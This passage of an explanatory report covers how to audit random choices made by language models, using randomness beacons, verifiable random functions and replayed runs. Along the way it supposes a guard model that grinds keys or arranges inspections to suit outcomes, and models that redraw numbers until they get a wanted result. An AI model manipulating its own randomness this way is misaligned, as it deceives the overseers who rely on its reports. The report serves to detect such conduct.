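When a beacon's number replaces the self-generated string, people no longer need to check whether the model wrote the string before choosing an answer. They can check the public record to see whether the rule came before the number, then recompute the choice from the two. They still have to trust that the beacon's operator didn't choose or leak the number. Combining numbers from several independent operators reduces this risk, since one fair and unpredictable number is enough if the others were fixed without knowledge of it.

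A beacon alone doesn't suit a model that guards servers, because the attacker can read the same number and work out which server the model will inspect.

### Verifiable random functions

Silvio Micali, Michael Rabin and Salil Vadhan introduced verifiable random functions in 1999. With such a function, a user can compute a number in secret and later prove that they computed it correctly. The user has a secret key and publishes a matching public key. For any input, the user computes one output and a proof with the secret key. The output looks random to everyone else. Anyone with the public key can check the proof, and the user can't create a valid proof for a different output.

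In the server patrol, the input could be "inspection 4,817". The guard's software would compute the output, convert it to a number between 0 and 1, and select the server whose published range contains that number. After the inspection, it would release the output and the proof. The attacker couldn't have predicted the choice, and the server's owners could confirm that the guard hadn't swapped it for a more convenient one.

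The published key and ranges fix the rule in advance, the proof confirms the number, and the remaining steps are easy to recompute. But the guard can calculate every future output, so it could try many keys before publishing one or arrange the inspections to suit the results. Adding a beacon number to each input prevents this, because the guard can't know that number when it publishes the key. The attacker still can't compute the output without the secret key.

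### Replaying a run

An auditor can also try to reproduce the model's reply, which requires the exact prompt, model version, software, settings, and sampler seed. If the rerun produces identical text, nobody edited the reply. A full replay also recovers the reasoning trace, which shows whether the rule came before the string and whether the model discarded other strings. The replay can't show whether the model had already selected an answer internally before writing anything.

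Replay works only if the calculations are exactly repeatable, and many servers aren't set up for that. With a commercial model, the provider would have to run the replay or give an auditor access.

Replaying only the outside random numbers is much easier. Foster generated each number from a fixed master seed, an identifier for the decision and the position of the draw within it, and never showed the seeds to the models. An audit program regenerated every number and confirmed that each recorded choice matched the model's final reply. The records also include every extra number a model requested, so they would show if a model had kept drawing until it got a particular result. Only Qwen3.8 and Nemotron requested more than one number, in 30 and 17 of their valid decisions respectively.

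Recording a seed doesn't prove it was the first one tried. A school could test four seeds and keep the one that gave the result it wanted, and the replay would still match. To rule this out, the school could publish the prompt and settings, then take the sampler's seed from a beacon number released later. Neither the school nor the model could then choose the result, and anyone with access to the model could reproduce the whole run. The coin could still be biased, because a model that turns most seeds into tails will do so with the beacon's seeds too. To check for this bias, the auditor would have to run the same prompt with many other seeds.
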